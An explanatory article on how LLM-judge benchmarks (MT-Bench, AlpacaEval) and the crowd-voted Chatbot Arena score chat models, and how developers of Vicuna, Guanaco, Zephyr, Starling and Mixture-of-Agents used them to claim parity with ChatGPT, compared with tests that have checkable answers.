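# Judging open chat models against proprietary ones with LLM judges and crowd arenas

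## How do MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena score a chat model?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A chat model is an LLM trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, universities and companies began to publish free chat models of their own. From 2023, some of their developers made parity claims, saying that a free model equalled or nearly equalled ChatGPT or another named commercial model. They relied on three measures for evidence. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use another language model to judge the answers, while Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has members of the public vote on them.

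ChatGPT is a proprietary model, meaning customers can use it only through its owner's product or programming interface. Developers of the free models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter these open-weight models. The developer of a fully open-source model also publishes the training data and code. An open model's licence may still restrict its use. In the table of chat models in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023), published by LMSYS, the research collective behind Chatbot Arena, 19 of the 26 open models had licences that ruled out commercial use.

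Most of these models came from fine-tuning, which means training an existing "base" model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA 7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, on 52,000 demonstrations of how to follow an instruction. The work cost less than $600. LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.

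Fine-tuning of this sort changes how a model behaves in conversation far more than it changes the model's scores on older tests. The best known of these is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports MMLU scores of 47.0% for LLaMA-13B and 48.1% for Alpaca-13B, its fine-tuned descendant. On the paper's own MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, the same models got 2.61 and 4.53. A small Vicuna trained on only 3,000 conversations scored two points higher on MMLU than its base model (37.3% against 35.2%), but its MT-Bench score was more than double (5.95 against 2.74). Training the same small Vicuna on the full set of conversations did raise its MMLU score to 47.1%, twelve points above its base.

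The test's format explains much of this. Zheng and colleagues ran MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt, so a base model could do well by continuing the pattern and supplying a letter. A person who asks a question and then a follow-up sees quite different behavior. In one example, a user asks an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then requests three examples of the effect on daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated variations on "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B wrote three readable paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment, and OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Vicuna's answer. GPT-4 also called that answer accurate, although it said bond purchases may push interest rates up, when they usually push them down.

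### MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions of MT-Bench by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns, and the second depends on the first. In one writing question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In a maths question, the model is given f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and must find f(2), then an x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 0, the model can use its first answer to give x = 2 as the second.

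In MT-Bench, the model answers both turns of each question. GPT-4 then receives the question and the answer, and is instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a mark from 1 to 10. For the second turn, GPT-4 receives the whole conversation, because Zheng and colleagues found that it lost track of earlier answers when they split the two turns into separate prompts. It is instructed to focus on the second answer. The MT-Bench score is the average of the 160 marks.

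An average lets strength in one category make up for weakness in another. Maths accounts for 20 of the 160 scored turns, so a model that scores four points lower than its rival on every maths turn loses only half a point overall. It can make up that half point by scoring about 0.57 of a point higher on each of the other 140 turns.

 

In the MT-Bench table LMSYS published in June 2023, GPT-4 scored 8.99, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 7.94 and the best open model, Vicuna-33B, 7.12. Much of the separation came from the follow-up questions in the second turn. Two open models, WizardLM-13B and the larger WizardLM-30B, had almost the same average on the first turn (7.12 and 7.13), but on the second the 13B model dropped to 5.59 and the 30B model only to 6.89. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on second turns than on first ones.

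Marking one answer at a time is called single-answer grading. Zheng and colleagues describe two other formats, one of which is pairwise comparison, where the judge receives one question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison suits fine distinctions, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. Thirty models make 435 pairs, which requires 34,800 comparisons over 80 questions, while single-answer grading requires 4,800 marks. Single-answer grading may miss subtle differences, and its marks are likely to shift if someone replaces the judge, so a 7.1 from one version of GPT-4 isn't necessarily equivalent to a 7.1 from another.

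Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the judge's prompt and works with either format. Zheng and colleagues introduced it because GPT-4 would accept wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. They had GPT-4 solve each problem first, then included its solution in the judging prompt. In 20 trial judgements on maths questions, GPT-4 marked an incorrect answer as correct 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 3 times with the reference.

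### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval uses pairwise comparison, but it compares every model with the same baseline model. A Stanford group built it to track progress while developing Alpaca and related models. The test has 805 instructions from five earlier collections, and each calls for a single reply. In the procedure described by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the tested model and the baseline both answer each instruction, an LLM judge compares the two answers, and the tested model's win rate is the average preference for it, as a percentage. The software shuffles the order of the two answers because judges tend to favour a position. If the answers are identical, each model gets half a win. The baseline therefore scores exactly 50% against itself, and if a model scores 30% against the baseline, the baseline scores 70% against that model.

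According to the project's documentation on the *AlpacaEval* page of PyPI, the public index of Python software, version 1 used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. Each comparison counted as a win, a loss or a tie. Version 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, and it scores each comparison by the probability that the judge assigns to each choice. If the judge prefers a model's answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on three instructions, counting whole wins gives 67%, while the weighted method gives 57%, because the narrow second win counts as 0.6 instead of 1.

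With these changes, GPT-4's win rate fell from 95.3% in version 1 to 23.6% in version 2, and Alpaca-7B's fell from 26.5% to 2.6%. The models had not become worse, but they faced a much stronger opponent and a different judge, so an AlpacaEval win rate is close to meaningless without its version. Since 2024 the leaderboard has also reported a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

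AlpacaEval's developers describe it on PyPI as a cheap stand-in for human evaluation on simple instructions, and they advise against using it to decide whether to release a model. They add that the simple instructions probably make the best proprietary models look closer to the open ones than they are.

### Chatbot Arena

The arena uses visitors' own prompts instead of a question list. Each visitor receives answers from two unnamed models and can vote for one immediately or continue the conversation first. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also describes "tie" and "both are bad" buttons for visitors who can't decide. The models' names appear only after the vote. The whole exchange is called a battle. LMSYS excludes votes from people who already know the names, and conversations that mention a model or its maker.

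LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) published the arena's first results, based on 4,700 votes on nine open models, with Vicuna-13B ranked first. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. English made up 77% of the conversations. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so the arena, unlike MT-Bench, mostly captures reactions to a first answer.

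To turn votes into a ranking, LMSYS first borrowed the Elo system from chess. Elo predicts each result from the two ratings and then adjusts them: the winner gains points and the loser gives them up, more of them when the result is a surprise. LMSYS later moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each competitor a strength and derives win probabilities from the differences, and which analysts can fit to all the votes at once. Both methods use the same S-shaped curve. If one model's arena score is D points above another's, its expected win rate is

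1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A 100-point lead gives odds of 10^(1/4), or about 1.78 to 1, which is a win rate of 64%.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the difference between two models' Chatbot Arena ratings matters. Vicuna-13B's rating fell from 1169 in the first week to 1061 in June 2023, after stronger proprietary models had joined, but this does not mean that Vicuna had become worse. In June, GPT-4 was rated 1227, 166 points above Vicuna-13B, which gave it an expected win rate of 72% against that model. GPT-3.5-turbo, rated 1130, would be expected to beat Vicuna-13B about 60% of the time. The formula does not account for ties separately. LMSYS compared its predictions with the results of battles that had a winner and found that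 they matched fairly well.

The same arithmetic allows a comparison with AlpacaEval. In version 1, ChatGPT beat the baseline 86.1% of the time, odds of about 6.2 to 1, and Vicuna-13B did so 70.4% of the time, about 2.4 to 1. If those odds combine as arena ratings do, ChatGPT should beat Vicuna-13B in about 72% of direct comparisons, compared with the arena's 60%. The prompts and judges differ, and the model versions may too, so these figures are only indicative. They fit a remark by AlpacaEval's developers that the gap between open models and OpenAI's is wider on their leaderboard than on LMSYS's.

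### The three measures in 2026

Chatbot Arena is the only one of the three with clear signs of active upkeep. It began as a project of LMSYS and the University of California, Berkeley, and moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It then became a company called LMArena (Maginative, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*) and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. That month, LMArena (2026) reported more than five million monthly users and a valuation of $1.7 billion. Its revenue comes from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other businesses. Sacra, which publishes research for investors, counted ten million monthly visitors in June 2026 and 82 million votes since the arena began.

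AlpacaEval is still used but no longer actively developed. The *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval* page in beam's software directory lists the code as stale, with its last change about a year old. Researchers still report results on the benchmark, and Wizwand's *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled (test)* lists several from May 2026. Wizwand also lists recent results for MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions that anyone can run.

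AlpacaEval's baseline is a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, so a 50% win rate today means matching a proprietary model that is almost three years old. Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a length-controlled win rate of 84.3%, according to Wizwand.

### What "parity" can mean

A claim that an open model matches a proprietary one can rest on equal average scores. In June 2023, Vicuna-13B scored 6.39 on MT-Bench and Google's proprietary PaLM-Chat-Bison-001 scored 6.40, so the open model had matched a proprietary one, though GPT-4 was 2.6 points ahead of both. Models with similar MT-Bench scores can still differ in how often people prefer them. Anthropic's Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5-turbo were only 0.04 apart on MT-Bench, yet Claude led by 48 rating points in Chatbot Arena, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 57% against GPT-3.5-turbo.

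Parity can also mean a 50% win rate in direct comparison. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) reported that Claude won 32 of its 66 non-tied battles with GPT-4, or 48%. Such a figure depends heavily on what the crowd asks. When Zheng and colleagues compared models by category on MT-Bench, Vicuna-13B won 47.5% of its comparisons in the humanities and GPT-3.5 won 53.8%. In maths, Vicuna-13B won only 18.0%, while GPT-3.5 won 63.8%.

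Sharing a rank in the arena is a looser form of parity. Each score has a confidence interval, a range that allows for the limited number of votes. Chiang and colleagues set a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Suppose three models have intervals of 1190 to 1210, 1180 to 1200 and 1167 to 1183. The first two share rank 1. The third has rank 2 because only the first model's interval lies entirely above its own, even though it overlaps with the second's. Models may share a rank because they are close in strength or because there are too few votes to separate them.

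Two models are equally accurate if they get the same share of questions with known answers right. Accuracy and preference can rank models differently. In the June 2023 table, the open model Falcon-40B-Instruct scored higher than Vicuna-13B on MMLU, 54.7% to 52.1%, but well below it on MT-Bench, 5.17 to 6.39. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 70.0% on MMLU and 7.94 on MT-Bench, so Falcon came closer to it on the first test and Vicuna on the second.

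## How were the scores used to claim that open models matched ChatGPT?

### Vicuna-13B: "90%* ChatGPT quality"

LMSYS made an early and much-repeated parity claim when it released Vicuna-13B on 30 March 2023, before MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena existed. The full title of the announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), is "Vicuna: An Open-Source Chatbot Impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT Quality". In the footnote for the asterisk, LMSYS called its evaluation with GPT-4 "fun and non-scientific" and said that more rigorous testing was needed.

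LMSYS trained Vicuna for around $300 on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations shared on the website ShareGPT. Vicuna is therefore an imitation model, meaning one fine-tuned directly on a proprietary model's answers. LMSYS called Vicuna "open-source", but released the weights for non-commercial use only and had no plan to release the conversations.

For the test, GPT-4 wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. These included roleplay, coding and maths, and Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity with no readily available figure. (MT-Bench also has 80 questions, but they are different.) Five chatbots answered them. LMSYS put Vicuna's answer and one opponent's into a single prompt and asked GPT-4 to mark each out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Adding up the 80 marks gave each chatbot a total out of 800 for that pairing.

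| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The headline comes from the last two rows. Vicuna got 638 marks to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, and 655.5 to Bard's 664, or 99%. In the opening paragraph, LMSYS rounded both down to "more than 90%* quality of OpenAI ChatGPT and Google Bard", and in the same sentence wrote that Vicuna outperformed LLaMA and Alpaca "in more than 90%* of cases". The first percentage is a ratio of marks, while the second is the share of questions on which GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer.

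Vicuna's total score ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which model it was compared with. Its answers were presumably the same each time, since LMSYS describes the chatbots answering first and GPT-4 comparing the answers afterwards. That 66-point range is wider than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. Vicuna even scored one point higher when paired with LLaMA than ChatGPT did when paired with Vicuna. GPT-4 was evidently scoring each answer partly by contrast with the other, so a total from one pairing isn't a fixed measure of a model's quality.

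The ratio is also not a meaningful share of quality, because the scale has no zero that means "no quality", in the way that zero weight means no weight. The lowest mark is 1, so a chatbot that answered every question with gibberish would still get 80 marks, or 12% of ChatGPT's total. In practice, marks stayed far above that minimum. LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in answering questions, got 513 marks, which is 74% of Vicuna's total in the same comparison, even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. If Vicuna had 92% of ChatGPT's quality, then by the same reasoning LLaMA had 74% of Vicuna's, and therefore about 68% of ChatGPT's.

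If we count from LLaMA's 513 instead of from zero, ChatGPT is 180 points ahead of LLaMA and Vicuna is 125 ahead, which is 69% of ChatGPT's lead. This figure mixes totals from different pairings and is no more the true share than 92% is, but it shows how much the percentage depends on the starting point.

The ratio also changed when LMSYS changed the test. On MT-Bench in June 2023, Vicuna-13B's 6.39 was 80% of GPT-3.5-turbo's 7.94, and LLaMA's 2.61 was only 41% of Vicuna's score. The questions and the marking format were different, and the version of Vicuna may have been too. With LLaMA's score again as the starting point, Vicuna covers 71% of the distance to GPT-3.5-turbo, close to the 69% from March. The agreement may be luck, but it suggests that much of the drop from 92% to 80% came from the judge using more of the lower end of the scale.

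LMSYS also published a plainer figure than "90% quality". GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, and ChatGPT's as better on the other 55%. That is a respectable result for a $300 fine-tune, but it depends on GPT-4's ratings. LMSYS found GPT-4 "not very good at judging coding/math tasks", and considered Vicuna weak in maths, among other subjects.

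LMSYS repeated in the body of the announcement that the method was not yet rigorous, and later added a link to its fuller study of LLM judges. But the README for LMSYS's *FastChat*, the software for training and running Vicuna, gives the announcement's title with "90% ChatGPT Quality" and no asterisk. The Decoder's *Vicuna*, a report on an AI news site, was more careful. Its headline, "GPT-4 likes this chatbot almost as much as ChatGPT", at least named the judge, and the article twice called the evaluation "non-scientific".

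### Guanaco: 99.3% of ChatGPT

Two months later, *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reported a higher score on the same 80 questions. It said that its Guanaco-65B model reached "99.3% of the performance level of ChatGPT", "essentially closing the gap to ChatGPT on the Vicuna benchmark". The paper's main subject was a fine-tuning method, also called QLoRA, that uses less memory. The method compresses a model's weights to four bits each, freezes them, and trains only a small set of added weights. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA needs more than 780 GB of graphics memory, while QLoRA needs less than 48 GB, so one professional graphics card could do the job in 24 hours.

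Guanaco was trained on 9,209 examples from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations whose guidelines forbade contributors from using GPT models. It was therefore not an imitation model, and direct copying of ChatGPT's answers can't explain its score, though it might explain Vicuna's.

GPT-4 again marked both answers out of ten, and Dettmers and colleagues expressed each model's marks as a percentage of ChatGPT's (here GPT-3.5-turbo). Because GPT-4 gave higher marks to whichever answer came first, they ran the test in both orders. Guanaco-65B got 96.7% with ChatGPT's answer first and 101.9% with its own first. The mean is 99.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 94.9% to 103.7%. The intervals for Guanaco-33B, at 97.8%, and Bard, at 94.8%, overlap with it. The table lists identical scores throughout for Vicuna-13B and Open Assistant's 33B model, which looks like a copying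 error and makes the comparison with Vicuna unreliable.

The ratio has all the faults of Vicuna's, including one that Dettmers and colleagues pointed out. They thought the intervals were so wide because nobody had specified the scale, leaving it unclear what an 8 out of 10 means from one question to the next. They recommended asking judges to choose between two answers instead, and turning the choices into Elo ratings. They did this with GPT-4 and with people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

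| Model | People, 80 Vicuna questions | GPT-4, 80 Vicuna questions | GPT-4, 953 Open Assistant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 | 992 | 1002 |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |

Human raters put Guanaco-65B 107 points above ChatGPT, an expected win rate of 65%, which is a better result for Guanaco than the headline claim. The same raters put Guanaco-7B, a model about a ninth of the size, 94 points above ChatGPT, an expected win rate of 63%. That placed it higher than Guanaco-13B and level with Guanaco-33B. With GPT-4 as the judge, Guanaco-7B's expected win rate against ChatGPT was only 38%. Dettmers and colleagues evidently didn't believe the human raters about the 7B model, since they wrote in the same paper that fine-tuned 7B models "do not reach the quality of ChatGPT".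 If the raters were wrong about that model, there is little reason to trust them about the 65B one.

The choice of questions also affected the results. On 953 user messages from Open Assistant, ChatGPT moved ahead of Guanaco-65B, though the seven-point lead made them practically level. Guanaco might have been expected to do better on these messages, which came from the validation part of the collection it was trained on. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that Vicuna's 80 questions favour open models. *OpenChat* (2023) shows a more extreme difference between question sets. With GPT-4 as the judge, the open model OpenChat-13B had a win rate against GPT-3.5-turbo of 57.5% on MT-Bench and 85.0% on Vicuna's questions. The paper's summary figure of 77.3% averages these two with a win rate on AlpacaEval, where the opponent was the much weaker text-davinci-003.

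Guanaco did worse on the measures that LMSYS published a month later. Guanaco-65B scored 6.41 on MT-Bench, 81% of GPT-3.5-turbo's score. In Chatbot Arena, where LMSYS listed only the 33B version, Guanaco was 65 Elo points behind GPT-3.5-turbo, for an expected win rate of 41%. The Mechanical Turk ratings imply 63% for the same pair. Arena visitors write their own prompts, while the hired raters all judged answers to the same 80 questions, which may explain much of the difference.

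In the abstract that reports the 99.3% figure, Dettmers and colleagues also warn that current chatbot benchmarks are "not trustworthy to accurately evaluate the performance levels of chatbots". When they compared answers from ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B by hand, they disagreed with one another about many of them. They suspected that a model's score depends heavily on how closely its training data resemble the test. They also looked for failures that the scores didn't reflect. When asked to factorise 1833, Guanaco answered that it was prime and then listed incorrect factors. The paper's own correction, 3 × 17 × 43, is also wrong, which suggests that human readers can miss arithmetic errors in a confidently presented answer too. That product is 2193, and the correct factorisation of 1833 is 3 × 13 × 47.

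More than two years later, the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) still repeats that Guanaco "achieved 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on the Vicuna benchmark" and calls this a testament to QLoRA's efficiency. The passage omits both the interval and the human ratings. By then, "ChatGPT" included models far stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo, so readers could easily think the sentence claims more than Dettmers and colleagues did.

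### Zephyr and Starling: small models on MT-Bench

By late 2023 developers had largely moved from ratios to scores on the new benchmarks. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the company Hugging Face, claimed that the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr-7B "surpasses Llama2-Chat-70B" on MT-Bench. Llama-2-Chat-70B is an open-weight model ten times as large, which Meta had trained on a great deal of human feedback. The paper compared Zephyr with ChatGPT in its discussion of results, where it called Zephyr "competitive with GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 2 on AlpacaEval".

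Zephyr began as Mistral 7B, an open base model, and went through two rounds of training. In the first it learned from about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5-turbo had generated. For the second, Tunstall and colleagues used a collection of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four different models that GPT-4 had rated. They took the highest-rated answer as "chosen" and one of the other three at random as "rejected", then trained Zephyr by direct preference optimisation, or DPO. DPO adjusts the model so as to maximise

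log σ(β(a − b)).

Here a is the logarithm of how many times more probable the chosen answer has become since the start of this round, b is the same quantity for the rejected answer, β is a constant, and σ is the S-shaped curve that also turns arena scores into win rates. Training rewards the model for raising the probability of the answers GPT-4 rated higher relative to those it rated lower.

GPT-4 was also the judge in both tests. In a trial with only the first round of training, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, below Llama-2-Chat-70B's 6.86. The finished Zephyr, which was also trained for three passes on GPT-4's preferences, scored 7.34, so it overtook its rival only after learning from the judge's own preferences. The improvement may still have been real, since GPT-4's ratings may well track things that people want. But the test could not show whether the model had become better or had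 only become better fitted to its judge, and Tunstall and colleagues listed the use of GPT-4 as evaluator as the main limitation of their study.

A month later, Zhu, Frick and colleagues went further in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, describing their model as "outperforming every model to date on MT-Bench" apart from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They made Starling-7B by further training OpenChat 3.5, which was based on Mistral 7B, using answers that GPT-4 had ranked.

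| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (version 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Starling-7B | 8.09 | 92.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| Claude 2 | 8.06 | 91.4% |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 95.3% |

Starling leads Claude 2 by 0.03 of a point and GPT-3.5-turbo by 0.15. MT-Bench averages 160 scores out of 10, so these leads amount to about five points and 24 points out of a possible 1,600. OpenChat 3.5, the model Starling was built on, scored 7.81 before the training on GPT-4's rankings, below both proprietary models. According to The Decoder's *Starling 7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, the researchers wrote that this training mainly improves helpfulness and safety and leaves basic capabilities unchanged. In the model's description on Ollama, a service for downloading open models, Zhu, Frick and colleagues qualify the claim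 in a footnote: "Further human evaluation is needed."

The models rank differently in the AlpacaEval column. Llama-2-Chat-70B is above Zephyr, and Zephyr is above GPT-3.5-turbo, which had beaten it by 0.6 on MT-Bench. Neither gap on AlpacaEval means much, because each win rate has an uncertainty of about a point. All these models were compared with text-davinci-003, which was so weak by then that they won around nine times in ten, leaving little room to tell them apart. Tunstall and colleagues collected results that even put an open model, Xwin-LM-70B, ahead of GPT-4, by 95.6% to 95.3%. They warned that AlpacaEval's prompts may not represent real use, and noted that Zephyr was much worse than the proprietary models at maths and coding.

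### Mixture-of-Agents: six open models and GPT-4o

AlpacaEval 2 compared models with a stronger opponent. In June 2024, Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* that their system of several models, "using only open-source LLMs", led the leaderboard with 65.1%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 57.5%. Several of the researchers worked at Together AI, a company that runs open models for paying customers and supplied the computing for the tests.

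The system works in layers. Six open-weight models each answer the user's prompt. Each model then receives all six answers, with an instruction to assess them critically and combine them into a better one, which yields six new drafts. Finally, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, merges those drafts into the answer that the user sees. Producing one reply therefore takes 13 model outputs. The method requires no new training, but the user sees no text until the last layer starts writing.

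Both percentages are length-controlled win rates against AlpacaEval 2's usual baseline, so GPT-4o and the open system were not compared directly. If their odds of beating the baseline combine as they do in arena ratings, the open system would be preferred to GPT-4o about 58% of the time.

None of the open models came near that result alone. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat scored 43.9%, Llama 3 70B 34.4%, and the best of them, WizardLM 8x22B, 51.3%. The procedure that overtook GPT-4o drafts and redrafts its answers, while GPT-4o wrote a single answer in one go. Wang and colleagues tested how much the redrafting contributes, using a two-layer version. Qwen scored 47.8% when it worked from one draft and 56.7%, within a point of GPT-4o, when it merged six of its own drafts. Using six drafts from six different models raised the score to 61.3%.

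Wang and colleagues credited the last step to diversity. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) disputes this, because it found on the same benchmark that combining several outputs from one strong model works better than combining outputs from different models. The original paper has a similar result. Its two-layer system scored 63.8% when WizardLM wrote all the drafts and Qwen merged them, which was higher than the mixture's score. Whichever explanation is right, a fair test of open against proprietary models would let GPT-4o redraft too.

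A reasonable reply to that objection is that customers care about the price, not how many drafts it buys. Wang and colleagues calculated that a lighter version, with two layers and a smaller model merging the drafts, cost about as much per question as GPT-4o did in May 2024. It scored 59.3%. For a buyer at those prices willing to accept the delay, the open system was a real alternative on this kind of prompt.

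The choice of column matters here, as it did with the small models. Without the correction for length, the open system scored 59.8% and GPT-4o 51.3%, but WizardLM alone scored 62.3%, more than either. On MT-Bench the open system scored 9.25 and GPT-4o 9.19, a gap smaller than the run-to-run variation of 0.10, and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than both, at 9.31. Wang and colleagues wrote that their approach took the top position on MT-Bench, but only a variant that used GPT-4o to write the final answer did so.

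### The claims side by side

Developers have also advertised arena rankings, as Meta did for Llama 4 in 2025, but every headline figure in this table comes from a GPT-4 judge.

| Claim | Measure | Actual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B has more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality (March 2023) | Ratio of total marks on 80 questions | 638 marks against 693; ChatGPT's answer was better on 55% of the questions |
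| Guanaco-65B reaches 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance (May 2023) | The same ratio, averaged over both answer orders | A range of 94.9% to 103.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo's marks on the same 80 questions |
| Zephyr-7B surpasses Llama-2-Chat-70B (October 2023) | MT-Bench | Average marks of two open models, one of which had trained on GPT-4's ratings |
| Starling-7B outperforms every model except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | MT-Bench | Average marks, with a lead of 0.03 over Claude 2 and 0.15 over GPT-3.5-turbo |
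| Open models lead GPT-4o by 65.1% to 57.5% (June 2024) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Merged drafts from six models, and single answers from GPT-4o, each against a GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 |

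## Do tests with checkable answers show the same gap?

The developers of Vicuna, Guanaco, Zephyr and Starling based their parity claims on judges' ratings of the answers. On a test with known answers, a program compares the model's reply with the correct one or runs the code the model wrote, so fluent presentation doesn't raise the score. A model with 90% or 99% of ChatGPT's ability ought to come close to ChatGPT on these tests too. In 2023 the open models mostly didn't, although researchers disagreed about how much of the gap cheap fine-tuning could close. By late 2026 the best open-weight models had come much closer to the leaders in crowd votes, but votes alone can't show whether their accuracy has improved as much.

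### What imitation models learned from ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, built imitation models of their own and ran both kinds of evaluation on them. They started from three base models: GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA. Their main training set combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, the site that supplied Vicuna's data, with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the messaging service Discord. To see what additional imitation would buy, they trained on amounts ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

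On Mechanical Turk, 71 workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. With both kinds of judge, the imitation models' ratings soon levelled off as the amount of imitation data grew, but rose with the size of the base model.

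Gudibande and colleagues then gave the models three tests with checkable answers: MMLU, HumanEval (short programming tasks), and Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia). Broad imitation of ChatGPT improved none of these scores, and some got worse. Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them, and fine-tuned LLaMA on those alone.

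| Model | Natural Questions score before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

For the 13B model, narrow imitation closed seven of the 11 points that separated it from ChatGPT. Broad imitation widened the gap to 16.

Part of this swing probably comes from the format of the answers. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a model trained to chat can lose the point by putting "Frank Sinatra" in a full sentence. The narrow training set taught the right format, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT for answers of "just a few words". Its 6,000 pairs are unlikely to have contained more than a fraction of the facts in the test, which suggests that LLaMA already had more knowledge than its scores had shown. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational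 training conflicts with the format of the benchmarks. The fall from 20 to 15 is therefore weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it first appears. It still doesn't support a claim of parity, because LLaMA-13B stayed four points behind ChatGPT even with the right format, and broad imitation did not help on MMLU either, where the answer is a single letter.

The models picked up ChatGPT's style far more readily. Gudibande and colleagues measured how often a model's answer resembled ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. When ChatGPT had written a list, plain LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data and to 81% after 150 million, close to the 83% for ChatGPT answering a second time. The correlation between the lengths of the two answers rose from −0.11 to 0.62, compared with 0.67 for ChatGPT's second answer. The models picked up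 an authoritative tone even faster. GPT-4 detected it in 57% of plain LLaMA's answers and in 99% after the first 20 million tokens.

Models pick up habits like these easily because they recur. Thousands of training conversations contain a numbered list or a confident opening, and each one reinforces the habit, while any particular fact may turn up once or never. The imitation set also had only 150 million tokens, about one for every 6,700 of the trillion that LLaMA-13B had already trained on. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets its knowledge mainly from this original training, and that fine-tuning teaches it how to draw on that knowledge. They add that training a model to reproduce answers it could not have worked out for itself may simply teach it to guess.

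One of the paper's examples concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The user asks how "actor-critic" methods improve on an older method called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the imitation model both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's list is mostly right. The imitation model's list claims that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic, and this was the main thing the user needed to know. A crowd worker with no background in the subject, earning about $15 an hour, would have trouble telling which list was more accurate.

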